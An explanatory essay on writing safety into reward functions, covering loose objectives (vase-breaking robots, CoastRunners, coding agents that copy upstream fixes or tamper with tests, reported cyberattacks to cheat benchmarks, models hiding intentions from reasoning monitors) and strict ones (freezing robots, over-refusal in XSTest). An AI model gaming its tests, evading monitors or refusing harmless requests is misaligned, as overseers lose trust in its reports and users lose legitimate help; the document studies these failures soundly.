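# Writing safety into reward functions: objectives that are too loose, objectives that are too strict, and attempts to reconcile them

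## What does it mean to write safety into a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game players and network controllers, and AI companies use it to shape the behaviour of language models. The agent's designers write the reward function, which is the rule that assigns the score. Training pushes the agent towards whatever that rule scores highly, so designers who want safe behaviour must either build safety into the reward function or enforce it with a separate mechanism. Harmful behaviour scores well if they leave too much out, but the agent does nothing useful if they forbid too much.

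At each step, an agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function gives the agent a number, called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, the setup is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning.

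Training aims at a total over time, and this can differ a good deal from grabbing the next reward. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for mobile users. It earns most right now by hovering over a dense crowd, but with a nearly empty battery it does better over the whole mission by leaving to recharge. The total is the return:

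G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. The same policy can produce different returns on different runs because the policy or the environment can be random. The agent learns to maximise the expected return, which is the average over those runs.

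The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not they managed to write it down. Training uses only the proxy objective, which is the reward function they actually wrote. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates the difference with a robot that carries a mug. The designers want the mug in its new place within a certain time, with the mug and everything else in the room intact. They might approximate this reasonably well, though not fully, with a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot.

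According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), even expert practitioners commonly design reward functions by trial and error, and the results still contain redundant terms, produce behaviour that people would not have preferred, and lead to reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent scores highly on the proxy in a way that defeats the intended objective.

### A robot, a vase and two routes

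For example, a delivery robot might have to carry a parcel across a building. Its reward function gives 10 for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for each step. A vase stands close to the short route and farther from the long one.

| Choice | Steps | Return | Chance of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.10 |
| Long route | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0.01 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

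The designers want the robot to take the long route, which breaks about 10 vases per thousand deliveries, compared with about 100 on the short route. They think this is worth four extra steps per trip. But suppose they had only the parcel and the time in mind when they wrote the reward function, so broken vases don't affect the score. The robot then takes the short route, which scores 6, over the long route, which scores 2. It has not malfunctioned, and more training would only make it take the short route more reliably.

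An objective like this one is too loose, because some harmful behaviour scores at least as well as the behaviour the designers want. An objective is too strict if it forbids harmless, useful behaviour or scores it below doing nothing.

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential list of research problems. It describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. According to the paper, the robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its path, because an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives all the others no weight. Any advantage on the task, however tiny, then outweighs the damage, so the delivery robot would still choose the short route if it saved a single step.

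The obvious fix is to subtract points for a broken vase. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works if someone thought of the vase in advance, but point out that it doesn't cover damage nobody anticipated, such as a short-circuited socket or a damaged wall. Later sections cover how large the penalty should be and whether a fixed limit on breakages would work better.

### A wrong objective and a right one badly learned

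Amodei and colleagues distinguish two sources of accidents. The designers may write the wrong objective, so that even perfect learning would lead to harm, or they may write the right one and the agent may learn it badly, for instance from too little data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a standard example of bad learning, in which a video game agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training, collecting the coin is closely correlated with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to go to the end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent pursues the wrong goal, even though the designers specified the right one.

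Either fault can lead a robot to break a vase, so telling them apart requires a measure of what the designers wanted that does not depend on the reward function. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test environments built around this idea. Each is a board of at most ten cells by ten, on which the agent moves one cell at a time. In most of the tasks discussed here, reaching the goal cell earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1. Alongside the reward function, each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted, which is for the agent to finish the task safely. Researchers can write both functions for a toy world, but in a real project nobody has such a performance function, or they would train the agent on it.

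Leike and colleagues classify a problem as one of specification when the two functions differ, and as one of robustness when the functions are identical and the difficulty has another source.

Their side-effects environment resembles the delivery robot example. A box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight down is quicker but wedges it into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. Pushing it sideways takes longer but leaves it movable. In the version used in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), pushing the box down earns a visible reward of 45 and a hidden performance score of 35, while pushing it sideways earns 43 on both. An agent that sees only the visible reward gains 2 points by pushing the box into the corner, which the designers count as a loss of 8.

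Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. In the side-effects task, both learned to score well on the visible reward regardless of whether the box could be moved back. This test may seem unfair, since the researchers graded the agents on a rule the agents had no access to. Leike and colleagues accept that the agents were bound to fail, because they had no mechanism for such problems, but argue that real designers will put agents in the same position. That seems right, but it means the 2017 result mostly illustrates a problem that was already understood.

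Agents with more background knowledge might do better, and researchers have since tested language models on the same boards. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a description of the side-effects grid that did not mention safety. Under a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently, Gemini took the quick route in every final-round run. Claude's median performance was 38, about what one detour in three attempts would produce. When Gallego added a one-bit warning after each unsafe step, with no explanation, the median for both models rose to 43, the score of the safe detour. The models could find the detour but had lacked any sign that it mattered. The test is harsh, because the word "efficiently" favours the quick route and it is much harder to apply common sense to a cell marked X than to a vase.

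Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, went further and trained language models on the visible reward. One of their environments contains a tile that offers a shortcut. The visible reward subtracts 30 points for stepping on it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The hidden performance function subtracts the 30 points every time. After training, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored about 40 on the visible reward and about 25 on hidden performance. An agent that took the shortcut in every unsupervised episode would produce this 15-point gap. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures and showed no such gap. Hidden performance still rose during training because reaching the goal counts on both measures, so training made the model more useful without removing the harm that the visible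 reward left unpunished.

The robustness problems look different. In the lava environment, the visible reward is exactly what the designers want. Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow on a board with a safe passage past a lake of lava, then moved the passage by one cell. Average returns on the changed board were −78.5 for A2C and −72.5 for Rainbow, and agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Çağatan and Zhao's smaller models failed in another way when they had to cross an island without entering the water. Both the water and the goal end the episode, and the models treated the water as if it were the goal. Because each step carried a penalty, entering the water quickly scored better than wandering about, and training reinforced it. The reward function was fine, since reaching the goal would have scored far higher, but the models hardly ever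 reached it and so hardly ever received the reward that would have corrected them.

Leike and colleagues suggest giving specification problems higher priority than robustness problems. An agent that overcomes a robustness problem collects more reward, so training encourages it to do so, whereas a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to correct it. This argument holds only where the agent can still learn from its mistakes, and in the lava world the agents had no practice on the changed board.

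A hidden performance function is also limited because it scores behaviour and not the reason for it. In another environment, the agent should not avoid a tile that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of the models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training, scored close to the maximum there, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

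Even with a perfect reward function, an agent that learns by trial and error can cause harm, because it has to try actions before it has any evidence about them. Amodei and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. In the island environment, A2C and Rainbow both eventually learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The delivery robot would break about five vases in its first fifty trips along the short route, even if every breakage counted against it. Because reward arrives only after an action, developers of drones and other dangerous machines use simulation and safety filters outside the learner, as Bista notes.

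### Two error rates

An agent that does nothing can score lower on the performance functions in *AI Safety Gridworlds* than one that finishes the task unsafely. Standing still for a full episode of 100 steps scores −100, while finishing the task but wedging the box into a corner scores 35. Leike and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted the function to represent everything the designers care about, which for a delivery robot includes making deliveries.

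An objective therefore has two failure rates, the share of harmful behaviour it allows and the share of useful, harmless behaviour it prevents. Reducing one sometimes increases the other, but one can also easily rise without the other falling, as the delivery robot shows. The table above ignores discounting (γ = 1). If γ is 0.9 instead, a choice that looks purely technical, the short route returns about 3.9 and the long route about −0.9, which is worse than staying put. On ordinary days the robot still takes the short route and breaks as many vases as before. When a locked door closes the short route, the robot used to take the long one, but now it does not deliver at all. The objective now prevents more useful, harmless behaviour while allowing just as much harm.

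Researchers directly measure how often language models produce unsafe content in response to harmful requests (harmful compliance) and how often they refuse harmless ones (over-refusal). *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits both rates across many models, on the view that neither means much without the other.

*OPIUM* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, complied with 32.5% of harmful requests and failed to answer about 44% of harmless ones in full. Adding a "refusal vector", a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activations that is commonly used to make models more cautious, cut harmful compliance to 14.1% but raised the share of harmless requests without a full answer to about 62%, as the picture of a dial would predict. The paper's own method, which optimises for both goals together, brought the figures to 27.5% and about 39%. Both are better than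 the original model's, so some of that model's errors of each kind were avoidable. A trade-off remained, because the new method's reduction in harmful compliance was just over a quarter as large as the refusal vector's. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains over the refusal vector were much smaller. Both methods adjust a finished model, not a reward function.

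## What goes wrong when the objective is too loose?

Designers can make an objective too loose in two ways. They may leave out a harm, as with the delivery robot's vase, or they may reward something they can measure in place of what they want. In the second case, the agent may score well on the measure without doing what the designers wanted.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a bad measurement. The designers of a robot arm wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking is fairly difficult, so the arm flipped the red block over instead, which left the bottom face on top.

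The two faults need different repairs. Designers can fix an omission by adding a term, such as a penalty for breaking a vase. If they chose a poor measure, the fault is in a term they already wrote, and training pushes the agent to exploit it. The distinction isn't always clear, though. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better Lego reward would also require the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one, so the fault could equally be described as leaving those conditions out.

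### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking. Its researchers were training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other players. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

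The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores, and higher than a boat could reach by completing the course normally.

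Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy scores best, except in one form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. In that form, the designers assign each state a number, called its potential, such as the distance covered along the course. The bonus for a step is the discount factor γ times the new state's potential, minus the old state's potential. Ignoring discounting, a boat that circles back to where it started loses on the way back what it gained on the way out, so circling earns no bonus, whereas the points for targets didn't cancel in this way.

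### How bad can an omission get?

In the boat race, the reward measured the wrong thing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead studies rewards that leave things out. In its model, the reward function points in the right direction on everything it includes, but it is incomplete.

The model describes the world by L numerical attributes, and the designers' utility, U, rises with each of them. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the list of attributes and C also rises with each of them. Once all the resources are in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower limit. The reward function covers only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps changing the world to make this reward as high as possible.

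Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the designers' utility eventually falls to any chosen level, however low, under two conditions:

- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, which means closed and bounded.
- At least one attribute missing from the reward function has a low enough lower limit, so it can get very bad before it bottoms out.

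The result holds for every incomplete reward function that rises with the attributes it covers, whatever optimisation method the robot uses. Without compactness, it does not hold for at least one incomplete reward function.

When the set is compact, the reason is usually diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that U and C are sums of separate terms and that each further unit of an attribute always takes at least some fixed positive amount of resource.

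In a small example, a robot runs a building and divides its resources between delivery speed, x, and upkeep, y, with x + y ≤ 4. Upkeep can go below zero if the robot strips the building to make deliveries faster. The designers' utility is U = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each extra unit of speed or upkeep is worth half as much as the one before. Utility depends on L = 2 attributes, but the reward function includes only J = 1 of them, speed.

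| Speed (all that the reward counts) | Upkeep | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

At first the robot makes the designers better off, because the building started with plenty of upkeep and no speed. After the second row, each gain in speed leaves them worse off, and their losses soon roughly quadruple with every two units.

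Both conditions matter. If upkeep can't fall below zero, the robot has to stop at the third row, where the designers are as well off as at the start. If utility is 2x + y, with no diminishing returns, swapping upkeep for speed always benefits the designers, and the omission does no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Utility rises, levels off and then drops below its starting value. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

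The theorem gives no estimate of how long the decline takes, and it assumes that nobody changes the reward function during it. It also applies only if something can get almost arbitrarily bad. The delivery robot can break only one vase per trip, so the damage from its loose objective is limited. The assumptions fit a much more capable system better. A later section discusses a 2026 argument that such systems would cause catastrophe if they optimised fixed objectives.

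### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

The theorem shows that some proxies fail badly if an agent optimises them for long enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies could never fail, however the agent searches. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the intended objective and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

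J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no two policies have this property, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. This proxy sometimes gives equal scores to outcomes the owner ranks differently, or different scores to outcomes the owner values equally, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

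This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and does so with probability 0.9, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 0.9 to the owner. The second scores 0 but is worth 1. The owner values a clean attic and a clean kitchen equally, but the randomness makes the first robot worth slightly less than the second, even though it still scores higher on the proxy.

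Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite Markov decision process, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if it ranks them exactly as the intended objective does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. A proxy that scores every policy equally gives the agent nothing to learn from, so in practice the proxy has to match the whole ranking. Considering only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy doesn't remove this requirement. But if the designers can restrict the agent to a finite list of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from the intended one.

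Skalse and colleagues concede that this standard is arguably too strict. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the agent would never come across those policies. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward function would undervalue doing so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive, and argues that a better one would specify how low the true reward must fall before a case counts as reward hacking.

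The theorem therefore shows that almost no reward function comes with a guarantee against hacking, not that agents will hack almost every one. Skalse and colleagues mention earlier experiments by other researchers, who built deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five.

### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) deliberately creates a gap between proxy and true score to measure it exactly. A cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy score comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true score counts deliveries to the bin. Covering dirt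 therefore raises the proxy score but not the true score, as does picking it up without delivering it.

Osei first tried two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that hid all the dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy, the maximum, and had a true score of 0. An honest policy delivered an average of 3.6 of the four patches but scored slightly lower on the proxy, at 23.9. Osei then trained an agent on the proxy for 500 episodes on a single layout. Its final policy scored 23 on the proxy, used two rugs and delivered nothing.

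The remedy was a cost function that adds 1 for each patch the robot covers, and 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Osei subtracted twice this cost from the reward, so covering a patch with a rug gains 1 from the sensor but lowers the total reward by 1. The new agent also scored 23 on the proxy, but it used no rugs and delivered two patches.

On this board, the rise in the sensor's count over an episode equals the number of deliveries plus the cost. This is because the robot can make a patch vanish from the sensor only by delivering it, covering it or carrying it, and it carries at most one patch at a time. A hard cap of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that the number of deliveries is within K of that rise. Osei proved this but did not train an agent under a hard cap.

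The results are weaker than Osei suggests. Osei writes that the new policy neither hid dirt nor abandoned it, but by the paper's own figures, the policy gained 3 on the sensor, made 2 deliveries and incurred a cost of 1. Since it used no rugs, the cost must come from a patch it picked up and never delivered. The figures for the original agent don't quite add up either, because both agents ended with the same sensor reading on the same layout, yet Osei reports different gains for them.

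It is also hard to tell how much the penalty achieved by itself. The new agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the demonstrations dropped out of the agent's memory, and its true score fell back towards that of the original agent. The main limitation is that Osei designed the board and knew both ways of cheating before writing the cost function.

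### Coding agents that look up the answer

Developers of language models usually don't have this advantage. Many now train their models as coding agents, which run commands and edit files over many steps. In a typical training task, the agent is given the code of a public software project from before somebody fixed a bug, and has to fix the bug itself. It is rewarded if its version passes a set of tests. The tests are meant to check whether the agent has fixed the bug, but it can also pass them by finding the original fix and copying it.

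The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, describes such a case. The team knew that a project's history could reveal later fixes, so it removed the obvious routes to them before training. Later in training, agents began reconnecting their local copies to GitHub, which hosts the projects, or downloading the history with other commands. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to the project with a download keyword, and manual inspection suggested that the cheating had effectively stopped.

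Other developers have seen similar behavior. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports agents that copied finished code from leftover build files, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports agents that downloaded a published package to read its source code.

A few months after its first report, the Qwen team published a more systematic study, *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team reviewed agents' attempts in an environment from which it had already removed the known leaks. Agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% of attempts overall. Training reinforces whatever passes, so even a rare trick can become more common. Agents tampered with the test machinery about twice as often, but only 41% of those attempts passed. The pass rate may have been lower because agents tampered more often on bugs they couldn't fix.

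The team then added a monitor that checks the full record of each attempt for suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix, and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each round of training, a reviewing agent looks for new tricks and adds them to the monitor's list of patterns. The table gives averages over three sets of test problems. The last row is the sum of the other two rows.

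| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, nothing suspicious | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with a suspicious pattern | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model that cheated more. The improvement is large, but the monitor used in training was also used to count the cheating, so any cheating it doesn't detect is counted as honest work in the first row.

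*hacktrace* (2026) avoids this problem by using tests that the agent can't see. In seven of ten training runs without a penalty for cheating, the final model passed the visible tests on at least 90% of problems but passed all the tests, including the hidden ones, on fewer than 2%. Two other runs collapsed, and in the last one the model didn't cheat but solved nothing. Penalising shortcuts helped in some runs, but at least two penalised runs still ended in hacking.

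Reinforcement learning seems to be part of the cause. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings that offer a way to cheat. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and the model can score well by inventing a summary. They also compared four pairs of models in which developers had trained the second from the first, using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model cheated more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also finds more cheating after this kind of training in a similar comparison of two DeepSeek models. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes how this can happen. Models found some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used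 them more.

Greater skill may explain part of the increase, because the weaker models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found large differences between developers, with Grok 4 cheating most and the Claude models least. How a company trains its models evidently affects how much they cheat.

### Are these cases harmless and easy to fix?

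One can reasonably object that loose objectives have harmed hardly anyone and that designers can edit the reward function when they see a problem. OpenAI called the boat "harmless and amusing", and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to test a learning algorithm.

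But the record has worsened since then. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Some were trivial, such as a reward model meant to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins. More seriously, in July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. Rogero also cites research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. If that result is general, a harmless trick in training can lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere.

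Editing the reward works for faults that people have found. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon*, a form of continuous editing, removed nearly all the cheating it could detect. The Qwen team still concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, and that sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking. The team cites Skalse and colleagues for this, but they prove only that hacking is possible. The team's own experience of repeated patching is better evidence.

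Developers can patch a fault only if somebody notices it, and high scores are a poor guide to where the faults are. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), evaluators of OpenAI's o3 model began with suspiciously high scores. They found far more cases when they read every attempt on the affected tasks, because many attempts at cheating had failed. Before the Hugging Face attacks, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal system for over two months, and the company found out only when the system crashed. It patched the holes and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use the same system.

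Patches can also make the next fault harder to see. Developers often look for cheating in a model's written reasoning, but Rogero cites a 2025 study in which penalising the thoughts that a monitor flagged could lead models to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. Rogero describes a more successful approach called inoculation prompting, where developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed. The model then doesn't learn to cheat against instructions, and the developers can still see where their tests are weak. Nobody fully understands why this works, and it has known gaps.

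Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in the worst case, the designers can do no better than switch the robot off immediately, because it might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain in reward. But repeated correction is certain to help if the robot sacrifices other things only when this raises its reward, the designers always reward whatever currently matters most, and the world changes slowly compared with the time people take to react. In the building example, the designers would have to step in at the second row of the table. The reward is still rising there, so they would need another way to tell that upkeep had become more important than speed.

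The most advanced models may be cheating less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Rogero's review a few months earlier found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more or less often.

A patch that closes a loophole can also remove something useful. *Agent Lightning* disabled the standard tool for inspecting a project's history and blocked nearly all network access. The Qwen team had considered a complete network block unreasonable because coding agents need a connection to install software and read documentation.

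## What goes wrong when the objective is too strict?

After a few broken vases, the delivery robot's designers might add a rule against taking any route that could break a vase. The short route has a 10% risk of breaking one and the long route has a 1% risk, so the rule forbids both, and the robot complies by staying put.

Many safety rules have this weakness because they only list what an agent must not do, and an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. For a language model, refusing is the equivalent of doing nothing. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that refused every request would be perfectly harmless but completely useless.

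An agent can also stop acting under an objective that seems reasonable. Suppose the designers drop the rule and subtract 100 points for a broken vase instead. A skilled robot that breaks a vase on one long trip in a hundred averages 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is more than the 0 it gets for staying put. A beginner that breaks a vase on one long trip in ten averages 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8, so it may learn to stay put before it learns to steer well. Once it stops making deliveries, it gets no more practice and never learns that careful delivery scores better. Strictly speaking, this is a failure of learning, since the objective ranks careful delivery first, but a harsh penalty makes it more likely.

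Developers often teach language models what to refuse by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals. The models may then refuse harmless requests that look similar. When Röttger and colleagues asked Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, where to buy a can of coke, it refused, apparently because it took "coke" to mean the drug.

### The freezing robot

Robots often get stuck in crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the "freezing robot" problem. Once a place gets crowded enough, the robot's planning software rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours, even though a safe path usually exists.

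Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty about where pedestrians will go has "little to do" with the problem, though it had seemed the likely cause. A simple planner assumes that each pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed, with some random changes. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area where each pedestrian might be, and these areas soon cover the floor. Earlier researchers therefore built better models of individual pedestrians or capped the uncertainty by hand.

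The argument appears in full in a later thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013). Suppose the robot knows exactly where each of n pedestrians will walk. It looks for the path with the lowest cost

c(robot's path, path 1, path 2, …, path n),

which adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. The floor stays the same size, so as n grows the pedestrians' paths fill it, and the cost of even the best path rises without limit. A handful of people can cause the same trouble in a corridor if they walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. Perfect prediction only confirms that there is no gap.

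The planner's mistake is to treat these paths as fixed whatever the robot does. In reality, people in a crowd make room for each other, and they will often do so for a robot. Trautman's planner therefore predicts everyone's movements jointly. It starts with a separate prediction for each pedestrian and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

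1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets how strongly they avoid each other. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and drops to 0.1 or less if they touch. The most likely combinations of paths are therefore those in which the people and the robot all adjust to avoid one another, and the robot follows its own path from the most likely combination.

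Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people always give way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Under the joint model, the robot expects pedestrians to cooperate, but if one keeps coming, the new observations outweigh that expectation and the robot goes around.

Trautman tested the planners on a robot that had to travel six metres through the lunchtime crowd in a Caltech dining hall. Trautman stopped the robot if a collision seemed imminent and counted the run as unsafe. A planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, while the joint planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. A joint planner with cruder predictions of individuals was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, which suggests that modelling cooperation mattered more than predicting each person well.

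The planner without cooperation often crept along the walls to avoid people instead of freezing on the spot. This caution made it less safe, because its steering wasn't precise enough to keep it from hitting the walls. Another planner, which came closer to a strict rule, discarded any speed with an estimated collision probability above 0.3 and stopped if no speed was left. In dense crowds it hardly moved until enough people had left, and it completed no runs at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre.

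These results have limits. Trautman both designed the joint planner and decided when to stop the robot. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the joint planner consistently failed too. According to *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey of the field, planners trained with reinforcement learning still often freeze in crowds.

A reward function can become stricter as the surroundings change, even if nobody changes the rule. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a simulated robot to cross a three-metre square with 11 to 16 pedestrians in it, and penalised it for each person it came close to. In a dense crowd these penalties add up and can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. The researchers therefore weakened the penalty as the crowd around the robot grew denser.

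With 21 pedestrians, more than in training, the robot with the weakened closeness penalty reached its goal without a collision in 86% of runs, compared with 80% for both the robot with the full penalty and the robot with none. This gain is modest, given that repeated training runs of the other two robots differed by about 7 points. Zhang and colleagues also warn that large collision penalties can make a robot freeze, but their experiment doesn't test this because every version had the same collision penalty.

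### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal is a language model's version of freezing. To measure it, researchers need requests that are clearly harmless but look dangerous.

Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions by hand for XSTest, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word that also has a violent meaning, as in killing a Python process (stopping a computer program). Others ask about violence in video games, about historical events or about the private details of fictional characters. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so the test also has 200 unsafe ones that differ from them by as few words as possible, such as a question about killing a person instead of a Python process.

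Three of the researchers read the responses and sorted them into full answers, full refusals and partial refusals. A partial refusal might include a warning that killing time at the airport is unsafe, followed by suggestions for how to do it. The team tested two of the models with and without a system prompt that stressed safety. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation.

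| Model (2023) | Safe questions refused, fully or partly | Unsafe questions answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with safety prompt | 59.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 without it | 29.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B with safety prompt | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B without it | 1.6% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 0.5% |

The safety prompt prevented most of Mistral's harmful answers, but it also made the model refuse about one safe question in six that it would otherwise have answered. Llama 2 already answered none of the unsafe questions in full, so the prompt hardly improved its safety, yet it doubled the refusals of safe questions. Both the benefit and the harm of a stricter instruction evidently depend on how strict the model already is.

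XSTest has only 250 safe questions, so it can reveal a weakness but can't show that a model has none. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 harmless requests that models might refuse, including 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic requests to catch models that answer everything. Software generated the requests. The paper calls refusal a "false binary" because a model can help with part of a request or answer it in a safer form.

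### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Röttger and colleagues suspect that models learn crude rules about words, such as refusing anything that mentions killing. Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a video game but still refused to answer. If "kill" appeared mostly in harmful requests during its safety training, that training would have done little to teach the model the word's harmless uses. Röttger and colleagues couldn't check this because Meta hadn't published the training data.

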